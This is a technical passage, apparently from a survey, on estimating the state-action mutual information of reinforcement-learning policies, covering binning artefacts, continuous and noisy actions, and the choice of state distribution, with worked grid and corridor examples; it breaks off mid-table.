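Rate-distortion theory, which Shannon founded, studies how few bits a description needs if it may contain a certain amount of error. Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, use it to choose cells. Their learner observes an expert with policy π_E and tries to perform as well using a small number of cells. The method looks for a grouping φ that minimises

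H(φ(S)) + β Σₛ ρ_E(s) D(π_E(·|s)‖π_φ(·|φ(s)))

The entropy H(φ(S)) is low when there are few cells or when a few of them account for most decisions. The sum measures how far each cell's policy, π_φ, departs from what the expert does in the individual states, and β sets the weight of this departure. The distribution ρ_E gives how often the expert reaches each state from a given start, with later visits weighted less.

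The algorithm starts from a random grouping. It moves each state to the cell with the best combination of high frequency and a policy close to the expert's in that state. It then recalculates each cell's frequency and policy, and repeats these steps until little changes. Each cell's policy is the weighted average given earlier, so the sum in the objective equals I(S;A|φ(S)) for the expert. The method therefore favors cells that lose little of the expert's state-action information.

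Abel and colleagues tested this on an 11-by-11 grid with four rooms. The expert followed the optimal policy but acted at random 5% of the time. With a single cell, the policy lost about 0.45 in value, while two cells were enough for a policy nearly as good as the expert's. At β = 1 the algorithm found four cells, which roughly matched the four directions of movement. It found five cells at β = 2 and nine at β = 20, with no further gain in reward.

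When β is below 1, a single cell minimises the objective. For a given expert, I(S;A) is fixed, so minimising the objective is the same as minimising H(φ(S)) − β I(φ(S);A). The information about the action can't exceed the entropy of the cells, so for β below 1 this difference is smallest with one cell. A similar argument applies to a second version of the method, which assigns states to cells at random with learned probabilities. The objective therefore predicts what Abel and colleagues report, that this version barely improved until β reached 1, though they suspect the reason was a harder search problem. The first version improved even when β was below 1, probably because the algorithm stopped at groupings that weren't the best by its own criterion.

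The result also depends on ρ_E. A state that the expert almost never reaches has almost no weight, so merging it with states that require a different action barely affects the algorithm's objective. The cells may then work poorly for a learner that strays from the expert's path. Abel acknowledges in his thesis that no fixed distribution is likely to be available once the learner controls its own movements, but he proves that similar policies visit similar states. If the action probabilities of two policies differ by a total of at most Δ in every state, their discounted state distributions differ by a total of at most Δγ/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. With the experiment's γ of 0.99, the bound is 99Δ. Any two distributions differ by a total of at most 2, so the bound is uninformative once Δ exceeds about 0.02.

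### Abstractions that arise from information costs

Another way to choose cells is to simplify the policy first and then merge the states that end up with the same behaviour. Larsson, Braun and Tsiotras (2017), in *Hierarchical State Abstractions for Decision-Making Problems with Computational Constraints*, penalize an agent for departing from a default distribution over actions, and adjust the default to keep the average penalty low. If the default is the same in every state, the average penalty is proportional to I(S;A). When departures are penalized heavily, the agent chooses the same action in many states. Merging states with identical action probabilities loses no information about the action, so the penalty in effect produces the cells.

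Their example is a 4-by-4 grid with obstacles. The agent can also switch to a coarser view, in which each block of four squares is a single state. With no information cost, it plans on the individual squares, and the value of its policy from the start state is −4.22. The value is −4.33 at β = 0.5 and falls to −10.5 at β = 0.05, where the information cost is highest and the agent also starts to plan on the coarse blocks.

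Larsson, Braun and Tsiotras defined the blocks in advance rather than deriving them from the information penalty. They penalized moves between blocks less than moves between squares, so the agent only learned when to use the blocks. Because some actions are unavailable in some states, they also let the default vary by state, which means the penalty no longer exactly equals the mutual information. Finally, they averaged over a fixed distribution of states, although a simpler policy may lead the agent to different states.

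### Testing several nested resolutions

A practical way to choose a resolution is to compute the mutual information at several levels, each of which splits the cells of the level before. By the identity at the start of this section, the exact mutual information never falls as the cells get smaller if the occupancy distribution stays the same. The analyst can then report the level at which the mutual information stops rising and the finest level tested.

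An agent visits every square of an 8-by-8 grid equally often. It always moves right in one quadrant and always moves down in another. The other two quadrants each consist of four 2-by-2 blocks. In one of these quadrants, the agent always moves right in three blocks and down in the fourth. In the other, it always moves down in three blocks and right in the fourth. The middle column of the table gives the exact mutual information at each level.

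| Number of cells | This policy, bits | Random agent, estimate from 500 decisions, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.594 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 64 | 1 | 0.27 |

The mutual information stops rising at 16 cells, so the 2-by-2 blocks capture everything about the location that affects the action. Reporting 0.594 bits without saying that it was computed over quadrants would understate how much the agent responds to its location.

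The last column shows why estimates from limited data need more care. The agent in that column picks one of four actions at random everywhere, so the true value is zero at every level. An estimate from raw counts is too high by roughly (cells − 1)(actions − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits, where N is the number of decisions, which is about 0.27 bits for 64 cells and 500 decisions. If the cells are so small that the agent visits each one only once, every cell appears to determine its action, and the estimate rises to the full action entropy. Shuffling the recorded actions among the decisions and repeating the calculation is one way to check for this, since any rise that remains comes from the sample size. When analysts can read the action probabilities directly from the policy, those are better to use than counts.

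Mutual information can also stay flat at one split and rise at the next. In the first row of the two-room table, splitting the house into rooms adds nothing, but splitting the rooms into states adds 1 bit, so an analyst who stopped at the rooms would report zero. Larsson, Maity and Tsiotras (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Abstractions for Planning in Agents with Computational Constraints*, address the same problem in robot maps, where each square can split into four and the aim is to keep information about obstacles. They point out that an algorithm that stops when no single split is worthwhile generally misses the best map, and they use one that also counts the gains from later splits. For a policy, the simplest safeguard is to compute the mutual information at the finest level the data can support, even if it seems to have levelled off.

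The levels have to be nested for the test to work. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) describes a method that starts with coarse cells and refines them once the agent's remaining learning error is about as small as the error caused by the cells. States can belong partly to several cells, and successive groupings aren't necessarily nested, so the information about the action could fall from one grouping to the next. The method also has a different stopping point, which depends on how much detail the agent needs to perform well. In three small benchmark tasks, groupings that supported optimal performance kept between 13% and 32% of the effective number of state-action pairs. A policy's actions may depend on much more detail than that, all of which contributes to I(S;A).

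In a grid world, the natural finest resolution is the individual square. Continuous variables, such as a joint angle or a speed, have no finest resolution because their bins can always be made narrower, and the mutual information may keep rising without limit as the bins narrow.

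## Continuous states and actions

The mutual information between a continuous state and an action is finite for some policies and infinite for others. If the agent chooses among a fixed number of actions, the mutual information can't exceed the logarithm of that number. If the action is a continuous function of the state with no noise, the mutual information is generally infinite, and any finite estimate results from the analyst's choice of bins. If the action includes suitable noise, the mutual information is finite and depends on how strongly the agent responds to the state relative to the noise.

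### A definition that covers continuous variables

The sums used so far add up the probabilities of individual states, but an individual value of a continuous variable has probability zero. The general definition gets around this by sorting values into cells. A finite partition divides the range of a variable into a finite number of cells, so that each value belongs to exactly one. If [S] is the cell of the state under a partition P, and [A] is the cell of the action under a partition Q, then

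I(S;A) = sup I([S];[A])

where the supremum, sup, is taken over all finite partitions P and Q. It is the smallest number that no choice of partitions exceeds, or infinity if there is no such number. Cvitkovic and Koliander (2019), in *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning*, take this definition from a standard textbook because the more familiar formula, an integral over probability densities, fails when one variable is a function of the other. All the probability then lies on a curve, which has no area, so there is no joint density to integrate.

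A binned value computed from exact probabilities therefore never exceeds the true value, and, as with discrete states, splitting cells never lowers the binned value. Estimates from limited data can still be too high, as happened with the random agent on the grid.

### Discrete actions

With a continuous state and k possible actions, I(S;A) is at most H(A), which is at most log₂ k. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) applies the same bound to neural network classifiers, where the mutual information between the input and the chosen class is at most the logarithm of the number of classes, even if the input is continuous.

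Suppose an agent observes a position x that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It presses one button if x is below 1/3 and another if it isn't. The policy is deterministic, so the mutual information is the entropy of the button pressed, which is 0.918 bits for probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Dividing the range of x into equal bins gives the following values.

| Number of bins | Bin that contains the threshold | I(bin;A), bits |
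|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 1/2 | 0.459 |
| 3 | none, because 1/3 is an edge | 0.918 |
| 4 | 1/4 to 1/2 | 0.689 |
| 8 | 1/4 to 3/8 | 0.804 |

The agent always presses the same button within a bin, except in the bin that contains the threshold. There it presses one button two thirds of the time and the other one third of the time, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. With k bins, that bin accounts for 1/k of the decisions, so the binned value is 0.918/k bits too low.

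The value drops from three bins to four because the four bins do not refine the three. The four bins have edges at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, so the useful edge at 1/3 is gone. In the sequence 2, 4, 8, each set of bins refines the one before it, and the values rise. An analyst who went from 3 bins to 4 to 5 would get 0.918, 0.689 and 0.735 bits, and might wrongly suspect a programming error.

An analyst who can read the action probabilities from the policy can average over a large sample of states instead of using bins. The only error then comes from which states are sampled and how many.

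### Deterministic continuous actions

Now suppose the action is a number and the agent copies the state, so that a = x. If the analyst divides both ranges into k equal bins, the state's bin determines the action's bin, and all k bins are equally common. The binned mutual information is therefore log₂ k, which is 3.32 bits for 10 bins, 6.64 for 100 and 9.97 for 1,000. It grows without limit as k increases, so I(S;A) is infinite. A reported value of 6.64 bits for this policy would reflect only the analyst's choice of 100 bins.

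The same is true of many other deterministic policies. Suppose the agent's actions are spread continuously over a range in some share δ of its decisions, so that no single action has a positive probability. For any n, the analyst can divide the actions into n cells that each account for an equal part of these decisions, and group the states by the cell of the action they lead to. The state's cell then determines the action's cell, so the binned mutual information equals the entropy of the action's cell, which is at least δ log₂ n. This lower bound grows without limit as n increases, however small δ is. Cvitkovic and Koliander prove a similar result by the same method.

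I(S;A) can be infinite even if several states lead to the same action, as when x is continuous and a = |x|. Alemi and Fischer (2018), in *GILBO*, a paper on networks that generate images, state that the information is infinite only if the function is invertible. They give the example of the sign of a number drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, which carries 1 bit. The information is finite in that case because the sign has only two values with nonzero probability.

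A tiny change in behaviour can therefore take the exact mutual information from 1 bit to infinity. A controller that pushes a cart fully left when x is above 1/2 and fully right otherwise has 1 bit. A second controller that does the same but moves smoothly from one extreme to the other across the middle 1% of positions has infinite mutual information, although an observer would struggle to tell the two apart. If the actions are divided into one bin for each extreme and 100 equal bins in between, the second controller has 1.14 bits. With a million bins in between, it has 1.27.

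The mutual information stays infinite even if the agent occasionally acts at random. If the agent copies the state 90% of the time and otherwise picks an action at random, the binned value still rises by about 0.9 bits each time the number of bins doubles.

A finite recording can hide the problem. If the bins are narrow enough that each recorded action falls in its own bin, the estimate for a deterministic policy is log₂ N, where N is the number of decisions. With 12,500 decisions, the estimate is 13.6 bits for every such policy.

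### The same problem inside neural networks

Researchers in deep learning argued for several years over measurements with this flaw. The activity of a layer in a deterministic network is a function of the network's input, just as a deterministic policy's action is a function of the state. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained a small network on 4,096 binary patterns and sorted the activity of each unit into 30 bins. The estimated mutual information between the input and a layer rose and then fell during training. They called the fall "compression" and suggested that it helps networks deal with new inputs.

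According to *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021), Saxe and colleagues later repeated the experiment with units whose output has no upper limit and found no compression. They argued that the original units had produced compression because their outputs clustered near the limits of −1 and 1, where many different inputs fall into the same bins. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information.

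Neither group could have been tracking changes in the true value. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) explain in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* that a deterministic network with units like those in the first experiment retains every detail of its input in tiny variations of activity. If the input is discrete, the true information is therefore constant, and with 4,096 equally likely patterns it would be 12 bits throughout training. If the input is continuous, the true information is infinite. Amjad and Geiger proved that this holds for several common types of unit and almost every choice of the network's weights. The information is finite if the network's units output only a few distinct values, which is possible with some other types of unit.

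The binned estimates measured how the activity was arranged in space. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, gives the example of 512 data points in four equally large clusters. The estimate is close to zero if one bin holds all four clusters, 2 bits if each cluster has its own bin, and 9 bits if each point does. Geiger reviewed 20 sets of experiments, of which six found compression, five did not and nine gave mixed results. Much of the reported compression is consistent with activity that merely shrank or clustered.

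The binned mutual information depends on the size of the agent's movements. If a robot halves the size of every movement, this has the same effect as doubling the width of the action bins, and the mutual information falls by about 1 bit for each independent action. An analyst could wrongly conclude that the policy had become simpler, although the robot still responds to every difference in the state.

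### Finite-precision numbers

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so no variable in a program is truly continuous. Alemi and Fischer point out that the mutual information is therefore always finite. For example, a real number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 shares 26 bits with its 32-bit floating-point representation. The sign accounts for 1 bit, the digits for 23, and the exponent, which gives the number's rough size, for the other 2. The exponent takes its most common value half the time, the next most common a quarter of the time, and so on, which gives it an entropy of 2 bits.

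For an agent that copies x, 26 bits is a correct value of I(S;A), but it measures the precision of the number format. The same agent would have about 13 bits with 16-bit numbers and 55 bits with 64-bit numbers. A policy that used a more elaborate smooth function of x would have nearly the same value, because it would also preserve nearly every stored digit. Lorenzen and colleagues likewise expected 32-bit values to be too precise to show any loss of information in a network.

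They therefore trained networks that rounded the activity of every unit to a small number of levels before passing it on, which made the information finite and let them compute it exactly. The output layer showed compression in all their experiments. Among the hidden layers, only the last one did, and only with the type of unit that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had used. So the choice of unit matters, as Saxe and colleagues had argued, but the original finding wasn't purely a product of binning.

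Lorenzen and colleagues concede that they only moved the rounding to a different place, but where it happens matters. A motor that accepts 256 different commands receives at most 8 bits per decision, and replacing it with a more precise motor would change how the robot behaves. If the analyst instead rounds the commands after recording them, choosing different bins changes only the calculated mutual information.

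Another approach is to replace mutual information with a related quantity. *InfoQ* (2025), a method for deciding how precisely to store each layer of a network, uses sliced mutual information, which averages the information between one-dimensional projections of the two variables. Slicing doesn't help when the state and the action are single numbers, because the only projections are the numbers themselves. Cvitkovic and Koliander propose a measure that reflects how far a function is from being invertible. Their measure is the same for a = x and a = 5x, and 1 bit lower for a = |x| if x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, because the action no longer reveals the sign of x. These quantities may be useful, but their values aren't comparable with I(S;A).

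### Noisy continuous actions

Suppose an agent copies x but adds noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, actions wrap around at 1, so 1.03 counts as 0.03. The table compares this agent with the exact copier, using the same number of bins for the state and the action.

| Bins | Exact copy, bits | Copy with noise, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.32 | 2.32 |
| 20 | 4.32 | 2.82 |
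| 100 | 6.64 | 3.22 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 3.31 |
| No limit | infinite | 3.32 |

With noise in the action, the mutual information levels off once the bins are much narrower than the noise, because finer detail in the action doesn't depend on the state. The limit is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits because the action's range is 10 times the width of the noise.

For noise with a normal distribution, there is a simple formula. Let a = Kx + η, where K is the gain, or how strongly the agent responds to the state. The state x has a normal distribution with standard deviation σx, and the noise η has a normal distribution with standard deviation ση and is independent of x. The calculation uses differential entropy, the equivalent of entropy for a variable with a probability density:

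h(A) = −∫ m(a) log₂ m(a) da

For a normal distribution with variance v, this is ½ log₂(2πe v). The action has variance K²σx² + ση² overall, and variance ση² once the state is known. The mutual information is the difference between the two entropies:

I(S;A) = h(A) − h(A|S) = ½ log₂(1 + K²σx²/ση²)

If K = 1, σx = 1 and ση = 0.1, the ratio in the formula is 100 and the mutual information is 3.33 bits. Reducing the noise tenfold, to 0.01, raises it to 6.64 bits. Making the spread of states ten times wider instead has the same effect, although the policy is unchanged. When the ratio is large, doubling the gain or halving the noise adds almost exactly 1 bit. As the noise approaches zero, the mutual information goes to infinity, as expected for a deterministic policy.

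The noise may be part of the agent, since many reinforcement-learning programs learn a mean and a standard deviation for each action and draw the action from that distribution. If the agent has no noise, the analyst can add some to make the measurement. *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) recommends either this or rounding for neural networks. But as Geiger notes, the standard deviation of added noise plays much the same role as the width of a bin, so the result measures how widely the actions are spread compared with a distance that the analyst chose. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe a better option for networks, in which the noise is present during training and affects everything the network computes afterwards.

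The agent's own noise can also complicate comparisons, because agents often learn to act less randomly as training goes on. If ση falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and K stays at 1, the mutual information doubles from 3.33 to 6.64 bits, even though the agent's average response to each state stays the same. Researchers commonly switch the noise off when they test a trained agent, which makes the mutual information infinite.

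### Noise in every direction

With several actions, the mutual information can be infinite even if each action is noisy. Suppose an agent observes two independent quantities, x₁ and x₂, and controls two motors. It sends x₁ + η to the first motor and x₂ + η to the second, with the same random η in both. Neither input can be recovered exactly from its own command, but subtracting one command from the other cancels the noise and gives x₁ − x₂ to any number of digits, so the mutual information is infinite.

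Fox and Tishby (2016), in *Minimum-Information LQG Control Part I*, give the general condition for the mutual information to be finite when the controller is linear and the noise is normally distributed. Their controller has no memory and computes its action from the current observation. They use two covariance matrices, which describe how quantities vary together. The first is for the best estimate of the environment's state given the observation, and the second describes how uncertain that estimate remains given only the action. The mutual information is half the difference between the logarithms of their determinants, leaving out directions in which there is no variation. It is finite only if the action leaves some uncertainty in every direction in which the estimate originally varied. In the example of the two motors, the action removes all uncertainty about x₁ − x₂, so the condition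 fails.

Fox and Tishby also derive how much noise a controller should have if it must meet a performance target with the lowest possible information rate. A parameter β sets how much performance matters. Each independent direction of the estimate has a value λ, which is large if the direction varies a lot and ignoring it would greatly reduce performance. The best controller ignores every direction in which βλ is 1 or less. For each of the others, their solution works out to ½ log₂(βλ) bits, so a direction with βλ = 16 gets 2 bits. Because the task and β determine the noise level, the resulting information rate is easier to interpret than one that depends on an arbitrary amount of added noise.

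### Why differential entropy is not a substitute

For a deterministic policy with discrete actions, I(S;A) equals the action entropy H(A). For continuous actions, the differential entropy h(A) is finite and easy to estimate, but it can't replace I(S;A) on its own because its value depends on the units. If an agent moves its hand to a position distributed uniformly over half a metre, h(A) is −1 bit in metres, 5.64 bits in centimetres and 8.97 bits in millimetres. The value in metres is also negative, which makes no sense for a measure of complexity.

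The shortcut fails because it leaves out h(A|S), which is minus infinity for a deterministic policy. For a noisy policy, h(A) and h(A|S) are both finite, and converting metres to centimetres adds 6.64 bits to each, so their difference, the mutual information, doesn't change. Alemi and Fischer mention this as a reason to prefer mutual information, which stays the same under any invertible change of scale, even a nonlinear one. For example, *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* uses agents that draw a number from a normal distribution and then squash it into the range from −1 to 1, which leaves the mutual information unchanged. Clipping, which replaces any number above 1 with 1, isn't invertible and can lower the mutual information, so the analyst should use the action that the environment receives.

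Differential entropy does explain what binned figures measure. If the bins have a small width Δ, the entropy of the binned action is approximately

H([A]) ≈ h(A) − log₂ Δ

*Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (2025) uses the same idea to handle finite precision in neural networks, treating the precision as a constant added to the differential entropy. Comparing two policies by subtraction with the same bins cancels the constant and leaves the difference in how widely their actions are spread.

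### Workaround 1: the entropy of binned actions

The reward-per-bit figures in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* come from eight simulated movement tasks with continuous actions. For the main comparison, which uses deterministic policies, the researchers sorted the actions into bins before computing their entropy. They used 100 × |A| bins but described A only as the action space, so the bin edges are unclear for a continuous action.

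For an agent whose actions vary smoothly, the exact I(S;A) is infinite, so the binned entropy can't approximate it. Comparing agents using the same bins is still informative. The agent with a learned prior over action sequences often held some joints at a constant value and switched others between two extremes. Its low entropy reflects a real difference in behaviour, because a joint that switches between two values has at most 1 bit of entropy however narrow the bins are.

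Reward per bit is harder to interpret, because dividing by the entropy doesn't cancel the effect of the bins. Suppose one agent earns 600 points with 2 bits, or 300 points per bit, and another earns 1,000 points with 4 bits, or 250 points per bit. If both act smoothly, making the bins eight times narrower adds 3 bits to each. The first agent then earns 120 points per bit and the second 143, so their order is reversed.

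An appendix to the paper has a sounder method for agents that keep their noise. It samples 1,000 actions in every state, sorts them into the same kind of bins to estimate the conditional entropy, and subtracts that from the overall entropy. The bin width then largely cancels, as long as the bins are narrower than the noise. Without noise, the agent with the learned prior had the best ratio in five of eight tasks. With noise, an agent trained to produce actions that a standard compression program can shorten did best in most tasks. The two rankings need not agree, because removing the noise changes the policy, but only the ranking with noise is based on an estimate of a finite mutual information.

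### Workaround 2: a normal distribution in place of the marginal

*Deep RL with Information Constrained Policies* (Malloy, Sims and colleagues, 2020) penalises state-action information during training. The agents draw actions from a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on the state. The exact marginal m is a mixture of all these distributions, but the paper uses a single normal distribution q in its place. The mean of q is the average of the means across states, and its variance is the average variance plus the variance of the means. The algorithm updates the mean and variance of q as the agent acts.

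The identity for a fixed action distribution implies that the average log-ratio exceeds I(S;A) by D(m‖q), so the two are equal only if the agent's actions follow a normal distribution overall. The gap can be large. Suppose x is either −1 or 1, with equal probability, and the agent copies it with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1. The action reveals which of the two states occurred, so the mutual information is almost exactly 1 bit. Using the normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the actions for q gives an average log-ratio of 3.33 bits, as if the states were spread continuously.

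A second error arises because q treats the components of an action as independent. If an agent sends x to two motors with separate noise, and σx = 1 and ση = 0.1 as before, the true mutual information is 3.83 bits. The second motor adds only half a bit, because it mostly repeats the information from the first. If q uses an independent normal distribution for each motor, the estimate is 6.66 bits.

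Malloy and colleagues write that their estimate approaches the true marginal with enough experience, but in their supplement they state more carefully that it approaches a normal distribution, which is itself an approximation. This matters less for training than for measurement. A penalty on an upper bound still discourages complex policies, but its size is not a reliable estimate of how much information the policy uses. In their tests, agents trained with this penalty coped better than agents trained with a maximum-entropy bonus when the simulated robots' masses, friction and gravity changed by up to 10%. The difference was clearest with a four-legged walker.

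To measure the mutual information without the normal approximation, an analyst can sample many states and average the policy's action densities over them. This average replaces m in the log-ratio. With N sampled states, the estimate can't exceed log₂ N, so 10,000 states are enough only if the mutual information is well below 13.3 bits.

### What to fix and report

When actions are discrete, a report of the mutual information needs to include the number of actions and the method of averaging over states. If the analyst binned the state, the report also needs to include the bin edges, because the threshold example shows that the number of bins alone isn't enough to predict the result.

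When actions are continuous and deterministic, analysts should state that the exact mutual information is infinite and describe the value they report as a binned entropy. They should give the bin edges for each action in physical units, and the values for at least two bin widths. If halving the width adds about 1 bit per independent action, the value mostly reflects the choice of bins. Analysts should also use the same edges for every agent they compare. If the edges are scaled to each agent's largest movement, a bin will cover different distances for different agents.

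With noisy continuous actions, the essential number to report is the noise's standard deviation for each action, in the same units as the action, along with any correlation between the noise in different actions. Readers also need to know whether the noise belongs to the agent or was added by the analyst, and whether the mutual information figure is an estimate or an upper bound. A figure of 3.33 bits is hard to use alone, but a reader who also knows that the gain is 1, the noise is 0.1 metres and positions vary by 1 metre can reproduce the calculation and see what would change the result. The gain and the noise are properties of the policy, while the spread of positions depends on where the agent goes.

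## Choosing the distribution over states

The weights p(s) affect I(S;A) in two ways. They set how much each state's divergence from the marginal m counts in the average, and they also determine m itself. A state's contribution can therefore change even if its own weight and action probabilities stay the same.

### One policy in a corridor

An agent walks along a corridor of eight cells. In cells 1 to 7 it always goes right. In cell 8 it goes up, into the goal, and the episode ends. The policy is deterministic, so I(S;A) equals the action entropy, which depends only on w, the weight of cell 8:

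I(S;A) = −w log₂ w − (1 − w) log₂(1 − w)

This can be anything from 0 to 1 bit. The table gives its value for seven distributions.

| Distribution over states | Question it suits | Weight of cell 8 | I(S;A), bits per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run, agent stays at the goal | How does the agent behave once it has settled down? | 0 | 0 |
| Live, starting in cell 1 | How does it behave in a typical decision? | 0.125 | 0.544 |
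| Live, starting in any cell | The same, with varied starts | 0.222 | 0.764 |
| Discounted (γ = 0.9), starting in cell 1 | How does it behave early in an episode? | 0.084 | 0.416 |
| Uniform over the eight cells | How varied is the policy if every state counts equally? | 0.125 | 0.544 |
| Replay buffer, half from an old policy | How does the current policy respond to states met during training? | 0.063 | 0.337 |
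| Fixed reference, a quarter on cell 8 | How do several policies respond to the same states? | 0.25 | 0.811 |

### Long-run and live distributions

The long-run stationary distribution μ is the fraction of time that an agent spends in each state if it runs forever. It satisfies

μ(s′) = Σₛ μ(s) Σₐ π(a|s) P(s′|s,a)

where P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a moves the agent from state s to state s′. It suits tasks without an end, such as regulating the temperature of a building. Malloy and colleagues define the marginal action distribution with these weights. Their running estimate of it therefore depends on the agent's experience having approached the long-run distribution.

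Many tasks end, and researchers usually describe the goal of such a task as a state that the agent never leaves. If a policy always reaches the goal, its long-run distribution puts all its weight there, so the mutual information is zero however complicated the route.

In practice, a program puts the agent back at the start after each episode. Huang (2020), in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, treats this restart as an ordinary step. If the average episode length is finite under every policy, each policy then has exactly one stationary distribution:

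μ(s) = E[n(s)] / E[T]

Here n(s) is the number of visits to s in an episode and T is the episode's length. The condition can fail, for instance in a pole-balancing task without a time limit, where a good policy may keep the pole up forever.

Huang's model counts the goal as one step per episode, so in the corridor the goal and the eight cells each have a weight of 1/9. The action at the goal has no effect, but it still changes the result if the analyst leaves it in. The mutual information is 0.764 bits if the log records that action as "up" and 0.503 bits if it records "right". Dropping the goal and rescaling gives each cell a weight of 1/8 and the mutual information a value of 0.544 bits. This is the live distribution:

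p(s) = E[n(s)] / Σₛ′ E[n(s′)], for non-terminal states only

For most questions about what an agent does in an episodic task, the natural choice is the distribution of states the agent visits over whole episodes. The analyst estimates it by recording whole episodes and counting every decision once.

Recording many runs at a single time step is riskier because the runs may be synchronized. If many agents start from cell 1 together, they all occupy the same cell at every time step, so the mutual information measured at any one step is zero. Huang found the same problem in simulated robots. The distribution of states at a given time step settled after about two average episode lengths for a hopping robot and about 24 for a humanoid. It never settled for a running robot whose episodes all lasted exactly 1,000 steps.

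### Varied starts and two ways to average

Suppose the agent is equally likely to start in any of the eight cells. Every route passes through cell 8, but only the route that starts in cell 1 includes cell 1. Eight episodes, one from each cell, contain 36 decisions, eight of them in cell 8, so w = 2/9. The mutual information rises from 0.544 to 0.764 bits, although the policy is the same.

That calculation pools all the decisions, so long episodes count for more. The alternative is to calculate the share of each episode that the agent spends in a state and then average the shares. The agent makes all its decisions in cell 8 if it starts there, half if it starts in cell 7, and so on. The average share for cell 8 is 34%, which gives a mutual information of 0.925 bits.

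Huang points out that "time spent in a state in an episode, on average" can describe either pooling the time steps from all episodes or averaging each episode's share of time in the state. Huang also proves that pooling matches the long-run distribution with restarts. Pooling is the better default for a figure in bits per decision because it weights every decision equally. Averaging the shares suits a study in which each episode is one observation, such as one trial per participant.

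### Discounted visitation

Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, and the same factor can weight the states:

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(Sₜ = s)

*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that discounting makes later visits count less than earlier ones. With γ = 0.9, the decision in cell 8 counts 48% as much as the decision in cell 1, which lowers the mutual information to 0.416 bits. With γ = 0.99, the mutual information is 0.531 bits.

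These values leave out the goal, although the formula includes it. The goal has 43% of the total weight when γ = 0.9 because the agent stays there. Including the goal, with its action logged as "up", would give 0.999 bits.

Discounted weights make sense within a discounted training objective. They are harder to justify for describing behaviour, because an unusual decision late in a long episode barely affects the result. There is also no general way to convert a discounted figure into a long-run one. *When Do Off-Policy and On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Align?* (2024) finds no direct connection in general between the discounted and long-run state distributions.

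A paper's program may also compute something different from its formula. According to *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023), most modern policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy by adjusting its parameters directly, ignore the discount in the state distribution. If a researcher defined complexity with discounted weights but averaged over the states sampled by such a method, they would report 0.544 bits for the corridor instead of 0.416.

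### Uniform, replay-buffer and reference distributions

A uniform distribution gives each state a weight of 1/|S|. In the corridor it matches the live distribution only because the route from cell 1 visits every cell once. Suppose the corridor also has a side passage of eight cells, which the agent never enters but where it would go left under its policy. The mutual information is still 0.544 bits under the live distribution, but it rises to 1.272 bits under the uniform one. Most of the 1.272 bits comes from the difference between the policy's actions in the corridor and in the unvisited passage.

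A replay buffer is a store of past experience from which many algorithms draw their training data. Huang describes its contents as a mixture of the distributions produced by all the policies the agent has used:

p(s) = Σₖ cₖ dₖ(s)

where cₖ is the share of the buffer that comes from policy k and dₖ is that policy's distribution. In the table, half the buffer comes from an early policy that kept walking left into the wall of cell 1 until time ran out. The other half comes from the current policy, starting in cell 1. Cell 8 then has a weight of 1/16, and the current policy has 0.337 bits.

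That value takes only the states from the buffer and the actions from the current policy. If the stored actions are also used, the mutual information is 0.989 bits. Over the states each policy visits itself, the mutual information is zero for the early policy and 0.544 bits for the current one, so the higher value describes a mixture of the two policies rather than either one.

The analyst fixes a reference distribution r(s) in advance, for example from a standard set of test situations, and uses it for every policy. Differences in which states the policies visit then don't affect the comparison, but the mutual information has no meaning without r. If r gives cell 8 half the weight, the corridor policy's mutual information is 1 bit.

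### Bits per decision and bits per episode

I(S;A) is an average per decision. Some researchers instead add up the cost of a whole episode. With starts in cell 1, each move right in the corridor costs log₂(8/7) = 0.193 bits, and the final move up costs log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The total is 4.35 bits, or 8 × 0.544. In general,

bits per episode = E[T] × I(S;A)

if T counts decisions and the weights are the pooled live distribution.

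Bits per decision and total bits per episode can rank the same cases differently. When the agent starts in a random cell, it uses more bits per decision than when it starts in cell 1 (0.764 against 0.544). But it makes only 4.5 decisions per episode on average, so its total per episode is lower (3.44 bits against 4.35).

The total also isn't the number of bits needed to describe an episode. Someone who knows that the agent starts in cell 1 can predict all eight moves. The total is 4.35 bits because it compares each action with the overall action frequencies and ignores everything earlier in the episode.

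*A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (Tiomkin and Tishby, 2017) uses a default that depends on the previous state and action. In a deterministic environment, these determine the current state, so observing it adds no information and the total information cost after the first decision is zero for any policy. The default that minimises the cost for a given policy is the policy averaged over the possible next states. Tiomkin and Tishby instead derive a uniform distribution, which would turn their cost into a maximum-entropy penalty.

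### What earlier measures assumed

*A space of goals* (Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues, 2022) studies how information costs change the effective distance between places. Its measure, Decision Information, is the expected sum of log₂[π(a|s)/q(a)] along the way from a given start to the goal. The default q is the agent's policy averaged over a live distribution in which every non-goal state is equally likely to be the start.

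They compare it with several earlier measures. The table shows four of the measures for the corridor route from cell 1. The agent can move in four directions, and γ = 0.9 for the measures that use discounting.

| Measure | Default actions | States behind the default | Later steps | Corridor route, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRL | Uniform | None | Count fully | 16 |
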